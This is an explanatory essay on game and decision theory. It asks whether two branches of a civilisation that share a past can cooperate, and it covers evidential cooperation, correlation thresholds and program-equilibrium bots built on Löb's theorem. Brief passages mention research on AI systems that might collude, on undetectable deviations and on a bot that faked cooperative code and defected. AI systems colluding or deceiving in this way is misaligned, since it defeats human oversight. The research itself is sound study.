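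Halpern (1999), in *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, showed that standard counterfactual and knowledge operators can capture hypothetical knowledge. Samet had thought that it could not be reduced to the logic of counterfactuals combined with the logic of knowledge.

Joseph Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001) shows that Aumann's and Stalnaker's results are both correct. The results differ because the two men interpret "if a player were to reach this point" differently.

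His model resembles Lewis's. For each state of the world and each point in the game, a function picks the nearest state in which play reaches that point. If play actually reaches it, the nearest state is the actual one. In the nearest state, the players' strategies from that point on are the same as in the original state. These conditions allow Stalnaker's result. Aumann's theorem requires the further condition that, in the nearest state, each player still rules out any strategies of the others from that point on that the player had already ruled out. In the game with 3 each at the end, Bob knows at the start that Ann would continue at move 3. Under the added condition, he cannot begin to doubt this just because she has surprised him.

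Whether that is reasonable depends on what kind of rationality Bob thought she had. In *Behavioural versus Habitual Rationality and Backward Induction*, Clausing distinguishes rational behaviour from a lasting habit of rationality. He proves that common knowledge of rational behaviour and of the game's structure does not lead to backward induction, but that sufficiently high levels of knowledge about the habit do. People can know that someone has always acted rationally without knowing that she would do so in circumstances she has never faced.

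### Deciding with information one does not have

Even if people in A know the character of the people in B, they would have to work out what such people would decide using information that people in A don't have. A similar problem came up in a debate about whether rational people can agree to disagree.

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence. Michael Bacharach extended the result to decisions in 1985, using two assumptions. The first is that people are *like-minded*, meaning that they would make the same decision if they had the same information. The second is the *Sure-Thing Principle*, under which a person who would make the same decision on each of several mutually exclusive pieces of information would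 also make it knowing only that one of them is true.

Ruth and her colleague Omar illustrate the proof. Omar's source names the king at the time of the fire. One king reigned in decade 1, another in decades 2 and 3, and a third in decade 4. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth will dig at the ruins and Omar won't. As before, their common knowledge cannot exclude any of the four decades, so it must be true that Ruth would dig no matter which half her source pointed to, and that Omar would not dig no matter which king his source named. By the Sure-Thing Principle, Ruth would dig if she knew only that the fire happened in one of the four decades, and Omar would not. But they are like-minded, so they would make the same decision on that information. They therefore cannot have common knowledge that they disagree.

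Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that neither historian ever has that information, since in every state Ruth knows which half is right and Omar knows which king reigned. Bacharach's like-mindedness also requires Ruth to have a decision for "decade 2 or 3", information her source could never give her.

Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions*, shows a deeper problem. In his example, one person looks at a coin in a box while another watches her look. There are two possible states, heads up and tails up, and in each she knows which it is. If we try to describe her as ignorant by pooling the two states, she no longer knows which side is up. But she knows which side is up in both states, so we would also have to say that she knows that she knows it.

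*Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush, 2013) reads the Sure-Thing Principle as a counterfactual, which says that if a person would do the same thing in every case in which she knows more, she would also do it if she knew less. The paper adds imaginary states in which one person is secretly more ignorant while everybody else still believes she has her usual information. Nobody in an actual state thinks these states are possible, but they specify what she would know if she were more ignorant. The agreement theorem then holds again, and Ruth no longer has to decide what she would do with Omar's source.

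Tarbush did not write about branches, but his method suggests what people in A can reasonably ask. They can ask what they would decide if they didn't know how the coin landed, because imagining this only requires them to set aside information. His imaginary states don't help them work out what they would decide if they had lived through B's history, because that would require adding information they have never had. To work that out, they need to know something about B's later history.

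### Why the cause of the split matters

What follows is an inference from the game theorists' work, since none of them was writing about civilisations that split into branches. Whether knowledge of people's character carries over to another branch depends on what caused the split.

A fair coin is as likely to land tails among honest people as among cheats, so nobody could have learned anything about the ancestors from its landing tails. People in A can therefore assume that people in B would have started out with the character the ancestors had on the day of the toss. People in B could have assumed the same about people in A.

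People in A can therefore build a chain of knowledge much like common knowledge. They know that if the coin had landed tails, people in B would have known about the charter. They also know that people in B would have known that, if it had landed heads, people in A would have known about it, and so on. Samet's rule doesn't quite fit this case, because it describes what a person herself would have known, and people in A would not have existed if the coin had landed tails. Halpern's translation into ordinary counterfactuals avoids this problem. The chain is still not common knowledge in Aumann's sense, because no state contains both groups. Its claims are also only probable, because the archive might have burned.

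Now suppose there was no coin, and the split came when a council voted on whether to honour the charter. In A the council voted to honour it, as everybody expected, and in B the council voted to repudiate it. Just before the final debate, the two councils had the same members with the same memories. Perhaps somebody in B miscounted the votes, or perhaps the members in B came to believe that promises to strangers are not binding and taught their children the same.

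Suppose that before the debate the council had a 5 per cent chance of coming to believe this. If it did, there was a 60 per cent chance that it would repudiate the charter. If it did not, there was a 1 per cent chance that it would do so by accident. The chance of a repudiation out of conviction is then 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the chance of an accidental one is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Given that the council in B repudiated the charter, the probability that its members had changed their view of promises is 0.03/0.0395, or about 76 per cent. If a coin toss had decided the matter after the debate, the probability would still be 5 per cent.

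People in A are in the same position as Bob after Ann's surprising move. If they treat the vote as an accident, they can keep their beliefs about the council, as Aumann's assumption requires of Bob. In Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" model (1975), players occasionally make mistakes, and every departure from expected play is one of these mistakes. If people in A instead treat the vote as a sign of what the members had come to think, they have to revise their beliefs, as Stalnaker allows.

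People in A can't use Lewis's theory to decide between these explanations. The nearest world in which the council repudiated the charter may be one where somebody miscounted, because a miscount may be a smaller change than a new view of promises. But people in A want to know what B is probably like, so they have to consider every way the vote could have gone against the charter and weight each by its probability. If Everett was right, these possibilities are all real branches, and most of their weight lies in branches where the council meant to repudiate the charter.

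Some choices reveal less than this one. If the council had been evenly divided and one undecided member had settled the vote on a whim, people in A would have learned about as little from the split as from a coin toss.

Knowledge that would still hold if the coin had landed the other way may also discourage cooperation. If the ancestors broke their promises whenever it benefited them, people in A can be fairly confident that people in B inherited the same habit.

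## Does a shared past make one agent's choice evidence about the other's?

People in A lose 1 unit by giving, whatever people in B do, so they could know everything about the character of people in B and still have no reason to give. They have a reason only if they should expect more from B when they give than when they don't. Oesterheld argues that they should expect this if the two groups think about the decision in similar ways.

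His argument begins with exact copies, who always choose alike, and then changes them slightly. One copy has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and one reads the rules in Times New Roman while another reads them in Arial. These differences seem very unlikely to make one copy cooperate and another defect. The correlation between their choices gets weaker as the differences add up, but it stays strong as long as the differences don't affect how the copies reason.

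A large universe probably contains many agents who reason about such problems much as we do but want different things. Each sometimes has the chance to do a lot for another agent's values while giving up little of what it wants itself. If we take such chances, we have evidence that these agents do too, and we can expect to gain more from their help than we lose by giving ours.

Oesterheld doesn't think the correlation with any one agent has to be strong, because there are so many agents. Even if 99.99 per cent of them make choices unrelated to ours, a billion of the rest might each be 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. We could then expect 10 million more agents to cooperate.

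But with more agents, the help is also shared among more of them. In Oesterheld's sample calculation, everyone chooses alike, and each agent can either benefit itself or benefit k others picked at random. If all of them help, each receives help from k others on average, however many agents there are. By the same arithmetic, a billion weak correlations are worth no more than one if each act of help benefits only one other agent. They add up only if a single act can benefit a great many agents at once, as creating a forest might if agents all over the universe want forests to exist. People in A have one partner, so they need a strong correlation.

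### How strong it has to be

Let p be the probability that people in B give if people in A give, and q the probability that they give if people in A keep. Giving is then worth 3p − 1 to people in A, and keeping is worth 3q. Giving is therefore better only if the correlation between the two choices, p − q, is greater than one third.

This threshold depends on the exchange rate. If 1 unit of sacrifice produced 10 units for the other side, any correlation above one tenth would be enough. (The table takes the terms of the exchange as given, whereas Treutlein treats them as something the agents have to bargain over.)

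Whether cooperating is worthwhile also depends on how likely B is to exist. If people in A think there is an even chance that Everett was right, they can expect only half as much in return, and the correlation has to be above two thirds. If they put the chance at one third or less, even a perfect correlation is not enough.

A correlation can also be negative, so that giving in A is evidence of keeping in B. Oesterheld doubts that this happens much. If you thought that one agent in a thousand cooperated and then heard of one who did, you would raise your estimate. Also, the members of a group of three or more can't all be opposites of one another. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carl, then Ann and Carl always do the same. But two branches can be opposites. For example, the toss might have put one of two rival parties in power in A and the other in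 B, with each party habitually rejecting whatever the other would accept. People in A would then have even less reason to give than if the choices were unrelated.

### A disposition that both branches inherit

The shared past is the obvious source of a positive correlation between the agents' choices. Suppose both branches inherited from their ancestors the same disposition to be generous to strangers. It was equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which it was.

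| Inherited disposition | Chance of this disposition | Chance that A gives | Chance that B gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If people in A give, the probability that the disposition is strong is 0.9, by Bayes' rule. The probability that people in B give is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If people in A keep, the probability that the disposition is strong is 0.1, and the probability that people in B give is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which is above one third. The expected value of giving is 1.46, compared with 0.54 for keeping.

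Now a historian in A finds old account books that prove the disposition was strong. People in B will therefore give with probability 0.9, whether or not people in A give. The correlation is zero, giving is worth 1.7, and keeping is worth 2.7. If the books had proved that the disposition was weak, giving would have been worth −0.7 and keeping 0.3. Statisticians say that the disposition *screens off* each choice from the other. The choices were evidence about each other only because each was evidence about the disposition, which people in A now know.

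So an evidential decision theorist in A gives if she knows nothing about the disposition but keeps once she learns what it is, whichever it is. This violates the Sure-Thing Principle, under which someone who would make the same decision either way should also make it before finding out. A causal decision theorist will see this as a good reason to keep from the start. An evidential theorist can reply that the principle isn't reliable when the agent's choice is evidence about which of the two possibilities is true.

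As people in A become more confident about the disposition, the correlation shrinks. At 90 per cent confidence it is about 0.39, which is still enough to favour giving, but it falls below one third once they are about 92 per cent sure. Some research into the common past is therefore harmless, but thorough research destroys the evidence that the past supplied. Each group gains 2 units if both leave the account books unread and give, but neither gains anything if both read them and then reason evidentially, because both then keep.

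Oesterheld describes a similar problem with a meddling postal worker. You are about to post your reply in a game like Hofstadter's when the postal worker, who now predicts the players almost perfectly, tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. You later realize that he told everyone the same sort of thing, which is why nearly all of them defected. The information was useful to each player, but giving it to everyone left them all worse off.

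*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, notes that learning about one's partner seems to help in acausal trade but to hurt in ECL. It tentatively suggests that the two cases involve learning different things, which seems right. A trader wants to know how her partner's choice depends on her own, and learning this leaves the dependence intact. In ECL, the harmful knowledge is about what the partner will do regardless of one's own choice.

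Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) excludes such cases by assumption. It rules out observations that would correlate with another agent's action, and it lets choices correlate only because the agents think they may be following similar algorithms. The account books violate the first assumption, since the choice made in A is evidence about what people in B would find in their own copy. The paper's results therefore don't apply to an inherited disposition that either branch could look up. They might apply to an inherited way of reasoning, which is a different kind of common cause.

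### Noticing one's own inclination

People in A may not even need a historian. If a strong disposition makes people generous, it presumably makes them want to give, and they can notice that they want to. This is the idea behind the *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory, which Ellery Eells developed and some evidential theorists use to answer the smoking lesion case. The agent's urge to smoke, or tickle, already gives her evidence about the lesion, so smoking gives her no more.

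Oesterheld discusses a similar case of Yudkowsky's, in which 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Everybody should therefore chew gum, but an evidential decision theorist might abstain because chewing would be a sign that she has the gene.

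Oesterheld replies that someone who abstains after reading the study and thinking it over has learned nothing about her genes, because her reasoning already explains her choice. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain when we know that a sprinkler has been running. Arif Ahmed discusses this argument at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

The defence keeps evidential theorists from giving foolish advice about gum, but it also threatens cooperation between A and B. According to the table, people with the weak disposition give only one time in ten. But anyone who follows the calculation based on the table will give, whatever their disposition. If people in A give because they did the calculation, their choice is therefore little evidence of a strong disposition. The figure of 0.64 applies to people who act on their inclinations, but not to people who use it to decide.

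One of Hofstadter's twenty players, Scott Buresh, reasoned in much this way. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time and, assuming he was typical, expected about a third of the others to cooperate. He calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. Six of the twenty did cooperate, which was close to his estimate. When he heard that most players had defected, he was furious with them. He had assumed that they shared his inclinations, but he hadn't considered that they might also share the reasoning that led him to defect.

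### Doing the same sum in two places

Hofstadter compared his game to long division, writing that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it. Two pupils in distant schools might learn division from the same textbook. One might know everything about how the other was taught and still not know what answer the other will get, because she hasn't yet done the sum herself. When she gets 39, she learns that the other pupil will get 39 too.

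The textbook is a common cause, like the inherited disposition, but one answer is still evidence about the other even to someone who knows about the textbook. The pupil is missing a fact of arithmetic, which knowledge of the past can't supply. Oesterheld calls this kind of correlation *logical* and argues that it differs in kind from the correlation between a gene and a taste for gum. If he is right, people in A who have read all the account books can still learn something about B when they finish thinking.

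Suppose, in the example, that people in A know the disposition is strong but plan to decide by working through an argument about whether to give. They think it 70 per cent likely that people in B will decide by the same argument, from the same premises. Otherwise, people in B will follow their disposition and give with probability 0.9. If the argument leads people in A to give, the probability that people in B give is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If it leads them to keep, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The correlation is 0.7, which equals the probability that both groups use the same argument. People in A should therefore give if they think that probability is more than one third.

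If people in A conclude that people in B will give, and then decide to keep, they should expect people in B to reason the same way and keep too. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis, who adopts the rule that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. Dennis would benefit if the others adopted this rule, but they have no reason to care what his name is. If his reasoning is evidence of anything, it is evidence that another player, Dana, has decided that everyone should cooperate except Dana.

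The two groups can differ in most other ways, such as the poems they write and the trees they plant, and still reach the same answer to a simple question about giving 1 to get 3. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, the procedure they share determines what both do, so neither group controls the other or needs to simulate it.

A person's choice is stronger evidence about other people's choices if she has already settled on a way to decide. If she is still wavering between decision theories, her mood, her memories or the last argument she heard may sway her. Her decision then depends much more on her personality, so it gives her less evidence about anyone else's.

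The groups also have to act for the same reason. In Oesterheld's example, Anna bandages her right arm because it is bleeding, and she learns nothing from this about whether people with healthy arms wear bandages. Similarly, if people in A give because they accept the argument for ECL, they learn nothing about anyone in B who finds that argument ridiculous. A shared temperament helps little here. Having ancestors who taught the argument in their schools before the toss would help much more.

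### Who is to say how strong the correlation is?

If two copies play the same game a thousand times and cooperate every time, their choices are uncorrelated in the ordinary statistical sense, because neither choice ever varies. Oesterheld therefore treats the correlation as a matter of *credence*, a person's degree of confidence in a claim. The choices are correlated for someone who doesn't yet know what the copies will do and thinks they will probably make the same choice.

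This makes the correlation hard to check. A physicist with enough computing power could in principle tell people in A what would have happened had the coin landed tails. But if people in A are in fact going to keep, there may be no such calculation for what people in B would do if people in A gave. If both groups' reasoning is a fixed procedure, either giving or keeping is impossible for people in A, although nobody knows yet which. People in A will act in only one way, so they can never test their estimate for the other case.

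Two careful observers could therefore agree about everything they can test and still disagree about the correlation. Suppose that, from the same inherited records, people in A estimate it at 0.5 and people in B at 0.2. A gives and B keeps, so A loses 1 unit and B gains 3. Neither group has made a mistake that the other could point out, and neither will ever learn what happened. Two groups that would both have been glad to cooperate could also both keep, because each underestimated how strongly its own choice was evidence about the other's.

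People get better at reasoning by making predictions they can check, and the habits they learn this way may lead them to similar views about cases they can't check. A and B also start with the same textbooks and the same trained statisticians, so they are more likely to agree than two civilisations that never had anything in common. Their methods could still drift apart over the centuries, and they would have no results to correct the differences between their estimates.

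### Similar reasoning and different values

People in A gain nothing from learning that someone in B who shares their values will promote those values, because she would have done so anyway. To gain from cooperation, they need their choices to correlate with those of people who have different values. DiGiovanni doubts that such correlations are strong enough for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) to guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably even those of advanced superintelligences.

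Suppose the choice in A has a correlation of 0.8 with the choices of people in B who share A's values, and 0.1 with the choices of everyone else in B. Only the 0.1 correlation counts towards the gains from cooperation. Three times 0.1 is 0.3, which is less than 1, so people in A should keep.

Oesterheld is more optimistic, because he thinks values and methods of reasoning can vary separately. Evidential decision theorists can do the same calculation whether they care about art, suffering or paperclips. The disagreement is about why people accept an argument for giving. If they judge it by its logic, a shared education could keep A and B correlated long after their values diverge. If they accept it because it suits what they already want, the correlation will fade as their values diverge.

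*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts ECL in theory but argues that it need not change what anyone does. ("Cause prio" is short for cause prioritisation, choosing which problems to work on.) For ECL to make a difference, we would need counterparts with values different from ours, and we would have to know what those values are, how common each is, and what we could do to serve them.

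A shared past makes some of this easier. People in A know what their ancestors disagreed about, and the party that lost in A may be the one that won in B. *Implications of ECL* similarly suggests that helping the values of other people on Earth can give us evidence that people on distant planets are helping ours. We can be fairly sure that somebody holds those values, and we can serve them by supporting the people who do. People in A could likewise support whoever in A still thinks as people in B probably do.

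*Implications of ECL* also considers non-human partners, including misaligned AI systems, whose values differ greatly from what their builders intended. On Finnveden's assumption, whether a human's choice is evidence about such a system's choice depends on the human thinking that the two may be following similar algorithms. A shared past doesn't guarantee similar algorithms. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a language model that favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Such a model inherits a good deal from us because it learns from human writing, but further training can still change how it reasons about this kind of choice. Nobody has yet shown how large the effect would be in more realistic settings.

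### How alike people really choose

Ourselves a few years ago are the nearest thing most of us have to a counterpart with the same past. In 2020, an Othello player revisited 144 positions from his 2015 games and chose a move in each with his old move hidden. He picked the same move in 57 per cent of them, and in 76 per cent his old move was among those he still thought plausible. A chess player who tried something similar with games from the previous month expected to agree with himself about 80 per cent of the time but made the same move in only 10 of 25 positions.

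Agreement rates have to be adjusted for chance before they can be read as correlations. If two groups choose between giving and keeping, and each option is equally likely, they have to agree more than two thirds of the time for the correlation to exceed one third, so 57 per cent agreement would fall well short. But an Othello player usually has several legal moves, so agreeing 57 per cent of the time is much better than chance. On a scale from −1 to 1 that allows for the number of moves, the player scored 0.41. Each test involved one person and a board game, and neither is strong evidence about decisions that people reach by argument. Still, the tests suggest that a shared past can leave more disagreement than one would expect, even between the same man's choices a month apart.

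In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied whether people behave as if their choices were evidence about other people's. They had participants play the prisoner's dilemma and sometimes told them what the other player had chosen. Oesterheld quotes their results from a later paper by Pothos and colleagues.

| What the participant knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
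| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

This is the same pattern as in A, where people keep whether they learn that the disposition is strong or weak, but give if they learn nothing. A causal decision theorist would defect in all three cases. Kindness and concern for reputation don't explain the pattern either, since they should make people more cooperative towards someone who has already cooperated. Oesterheld points out that we would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, because that evidence is useless once they know what the other player did. The usual explanation is that the participants were irrational.

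Even on Oesterheld's reading, the experiment shows only that some people act as if their choices were correlated, not that they were, and 63 per cent of the participants defected even when they didn't know their opponent's choice. He also cites a 2009 study by Fischer, in which people who cooperated tended to think it more likely that their opponent would make the same choice. They may have cooperated because they expected to be matched, or they may have decided to cooperate first and then assumed that others would do the same.

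Oesterheld himself suspects that most people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. If so, the few who take the argument for ECL seriously are not strongly correlated with everyone else. If a philosopher in A decides to give, her choice may be good evidence about a handful of philosophers in B, but it is much weaker evidence about a parliament in B that controls the resources and has never heard of the argument.

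## Can each side rely on the other without an endless chain of predictions?

People in A who doubt that people in B reason as they do might still trade with them. They could give on the condition that people in B would give in return, and people in B could adopt the same condition. Each side then has to predict the other. What people in B do depends on what they predict about people in A, so people in A have to predict that prediction. It depends in turn on what people in B think people in A predict about them, and this chain has no built-in stopping point.

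Computer scientists have studied this problem using two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Suppose each branch leaves its decision to a program that runs the other program and copies its decision. A's program runs B's, which runs a new copy of A's, which runs a new copy of B's, and so on. Each copy has to wait for the next one to finish, so none ever does. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that a player could avoid predicting altogether, because keeping is the best reply to whatever the other side does, but then both sides keep.

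### Programs that recognise their own copies

The simplest way to avoid an endless chain of predictions is to predict nothing. A program can compare the other program's text with its own, then give if the two are identical and keep if they aren't. McAfee and Howard each described such a program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz built a general theory on the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), and traced it to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

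A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. If A and B both submit the text-comparing program, each gains 2. If people in A submitted anything else, B's program would keep, and A would get 0 at best. Even a causal decision theorist would submit the text-comparing program, because B's program reads A's before acting, so the choice of program in A affects what happens in B.

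Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that the players can reach and that gives each of them at least the payoff the others could limit her to. His programs contain no loops, so they always finish.

AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) is an interview about a game with the same stakes as the one between A and B. In it, Oesterheld explains why these equilibria are brittle. Cooperation fails if one program has an extra space, or says "if the programs differ, keep, otherwise give" where the other says "if the programs match, give, otherwise keep". Players can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text beforehand, and people in A and B could inherit one from their ancestors. But correcting a spelling mistake in just one branch's copy would end the trade.

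### Giving when there is a proof that the other gives

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program gives to it. FairBot gives if it finds one and keeps if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, because it gives only to programs that give to it.

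The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each gives only if it can prove that the other gives, which depends on what the other can prove. Both giving and both keeping look consistent. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one happens. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express claims about what they prove. Löb showed that if such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

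The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". (Gödel showed how to build self-referring sentences like this in arithmetic.) Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable, and from the two it proves S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and by Löb's assumption that S is true if it is provable, S is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, S is true.

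Now let P be the claim that A's program gives, and Q the claim that B's program gives. Barasz and colleagues prove that both give, even if the two programs have different texts:

1. If Q is provable, P is true, because A's program gives when it finds a proof of Q.
2. If P is provable, Q is true, because B's program gives when it finds a proof of P.
3. If "P and Q" is provable, then P is provable and so is Q.
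4. Therefore, if "P and Q" is provable, "P and Q" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "P and Q" is provable.

Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both give. A finite proof has replaced the endless chain.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also study a program that gives unless it can prove that the other keeps. Two of these programs keep against each other, even though each looks more generous than FairBot, because Löb's theorem now guarantees a proof of keeping. When one of them meets a program that gives only if it can prove that the other gives, it gives and the other keeps.

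FairBot gives even to a program that gives to everybody, so it sacrifices 1 unit for something it would have received anyway. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can also prove that the other program would keep when facing a program that always keeps. PrudentBot gives to FairBot and to copies of itself, but not to programs that always give.

No real program can search every possible proof, so Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. Two programs that stop searching at a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Even the limited search is impractically long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

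It may also be impossible to prove anything useful about an opaque program such as a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes letting a language model read the other program and judge what it will do. This is more practical, but the model can misjudge, so the method lacks the guarantee that Löb's theorem provides.

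### Giving now and then without looking

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) fixed the program that runs its partner. With a small probability ε, his version gives without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies that program's choice.

Suppose both branches use this program with ε = 0.05. A's program has a 1 in 20 chance of giving immediately. If it doesn't, it starts a copy of B's program, which has the same chance of giving immediately, and so on. The probability that the chain contains exactly n programs is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05. The average length is 1/ε, or 20 programs, and fewer than one chain in a hundred contains more than 100. The chain is certain to end. The last program gives, the program that started it copies that choice, and so on back to A's original program, which also gives. B's program runs its own chain and gives too.

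People in B do worse if they submit a less generous program. If their program gives with probability d, A's gives with probability 0.05 + 0.95d, so B's expected gain is 3(0.05 + 0.95d) − d = 0.15 + 1.85d, which is greatest when d is 1. With a program that never gives, B gains only 0.15 instead of 2, and A loses just 0.05. Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

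*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that cooperates if it can prove its partner will cooperate and a program that simulates its partner can also cooperate with each other. Two branches could therefore develop different methods and still trade.

Avoiding an endless chain is harder with three branches. If each program runs both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average when ε is 0.05, so their number grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a random sequence, shared by all the programs, that fixes the number of rounds of simulation. Each simulated program receives a shortened version with fewer rounds left. Ancestors could leave such a sequence to every branch, but nobody could be allowed to read it before choosing a program, because a player who knew it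 could tell the real round from the simulated ones and keep only in the real one.

### What nobody can read across the toss

All these programs can read each other as they are at the moment of decision, but people in A can't read anything that people in B have written since the toss. Oesterheld told AXRP that even people playing face to face have only a vague model of how each other's brains work, and no source code to run. He also finds it hard to tell how similar a brother with the same upbringing would be.

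Common knowledge of the charter can't replace the code, because the charter records only what the ancestors promised, while the code shows how one side's action depends on the other's. If people in A rewrite their program so that it keeps the promise, B's program reads the new version and keeps the promise too. B's copy of the charter, by contrast, would not change if people in A abandoned the charter.

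Duclaux and colleagues studied AI systems that might collude, but one of their theorems applies here. They say a player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always change how her program acts without changing what the other side observes. If both players can do this, and neither picks her program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then keep. Everything people in B know about A dates from before the toss, so they can't detect any later change of mind in A.

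The ancestors could prevent such changes by building a machine to make the decision in each branch and ensuring that nobody could alter it. But they could then build both machines to give, so they wouldn't need a program that reads its partner.

The theorem tests whether one side would gain by changing its program while the other side's program stays the same. An evidential decision theorist would object to that test. If people in B are good at predicting from the shared past what people in A will do, a decision by people in A to keep is evidence that people in B predicted it and kept too. People in A are then in much the same position as the player in Newcomb's problem, and causal and evidential decision theorists will disagree about what they should do.

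Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on programs with partial information about each other. They used eight simple programs and the same payoffs as for A and B. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight, and gave if it was likely enough to be facing one it would give to.

In one set of tests, the programs required a probability of 80 per cent to cooperate. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the partner's identity, neither side cooperated in any equilibrium. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of 50 per cent needed only 14 per cent of the uncertainty removed, while those that required certainty needed full access. These figures depend partly on a convention for treating a few outcomes that nobody has proved. Under the opposite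 convention, the programs still cooperated when they knew a lot about each other, but there was no single threshold.

The experiments suggest that programs can cooperate even when they lack a good deal of information. But the information they did have was always about their partner's current code, which a shared past can't provide.

Partial information can also mislead. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. People in B could likewise keep reciting the charter after they had stopped honouring it.

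### How accurate the predictions have to be

Suppose people in B use the archives they inherited to predict whether people in A will give, and give only if they predict that A will. Let a be the probability that their prediction is correct, and assume it is the same whether A gives or keeps. If people in A give, their expected payoff is 3a − 1. If they keep, it is 3(1 − a), because people in B then give only when their prediction is wrong.

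| Accuracy of B's prediction | Value to A of giving | Value to A of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 66.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Giving is better if 3(2a − 1) is greater than 1, so a has to exceed two thirds. Equivalently, the correlation, which here is 2a − 1, has to exceed one third. If people in A think there is only an even chance that B exists, a has to exceed five sixths.

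A good record of predictions doesn't guarantee this kind of accuracy. If nine civilisations in ten keep, someone who always predicts "keep" is right 90 per cent of the time. But she would make the same prediction about a civilisation that gave, so nobody has a reason to give in order to influence her prediction. Her accuracy is 100 per cent for those who keep and zero for those who give. These rates add up to 1, and their sum would have to exceed four thirds for giving to be worthwhile.

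Errors also build up when each side predicts the other's predictions. Consider a slight variant of Oesterheld's program that does not appear in his papers. Suppose each side gives without making a prediction with probability 0.05, and otherwise predicts what the other would do and copies it, but gets the prediction wrong one time in ten. If x is the probability that each side gives, then x = 0.05 + 0.95(0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)), which makes x about 0.60. It is this low, even though each prediction is 90 per cent accurate, because the chain has 20 steps on average.

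Poor predictors therefore do better with shorter chains. If both sides raise ε to 0.3, the average chain has only about three steps, and each side gives 84 per cent of the time. But each would also give 37 per cent of the time to a partner who always keeps, up from about 15 per cent.

### Why a trader needs assurance

Accurate predictions help people in A only if people in B act on them. If people in B always give out of kindness, or always keep, A gains nothing by giving. Let c be the probability that people in B give if they predict that A gives and keep if they don't, and assume that their choice is otherwise independent of A's. Giving is then worthwhile only if 3c(2a − 1) > 1, where a is the accuracy of the predictions. With 90 per cent accuracy, c has to be above about 42 per cent.

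People in B need the same assurance about A. If they think people in A are unlikely to trade on these terms, they have no reason to do so either. People in A who suspect that people in B have these doubts must lower their estimate of c, which gives people in B more reason to doubt them.

ECL doesn't require people in B to predict anything, as long as they settle the question by the same reasoning as people in A. They may never have wondered what people in A expect of them. People in A don't need to check what people in B will do either, and checking could even destroy the evidence, as the account books did.

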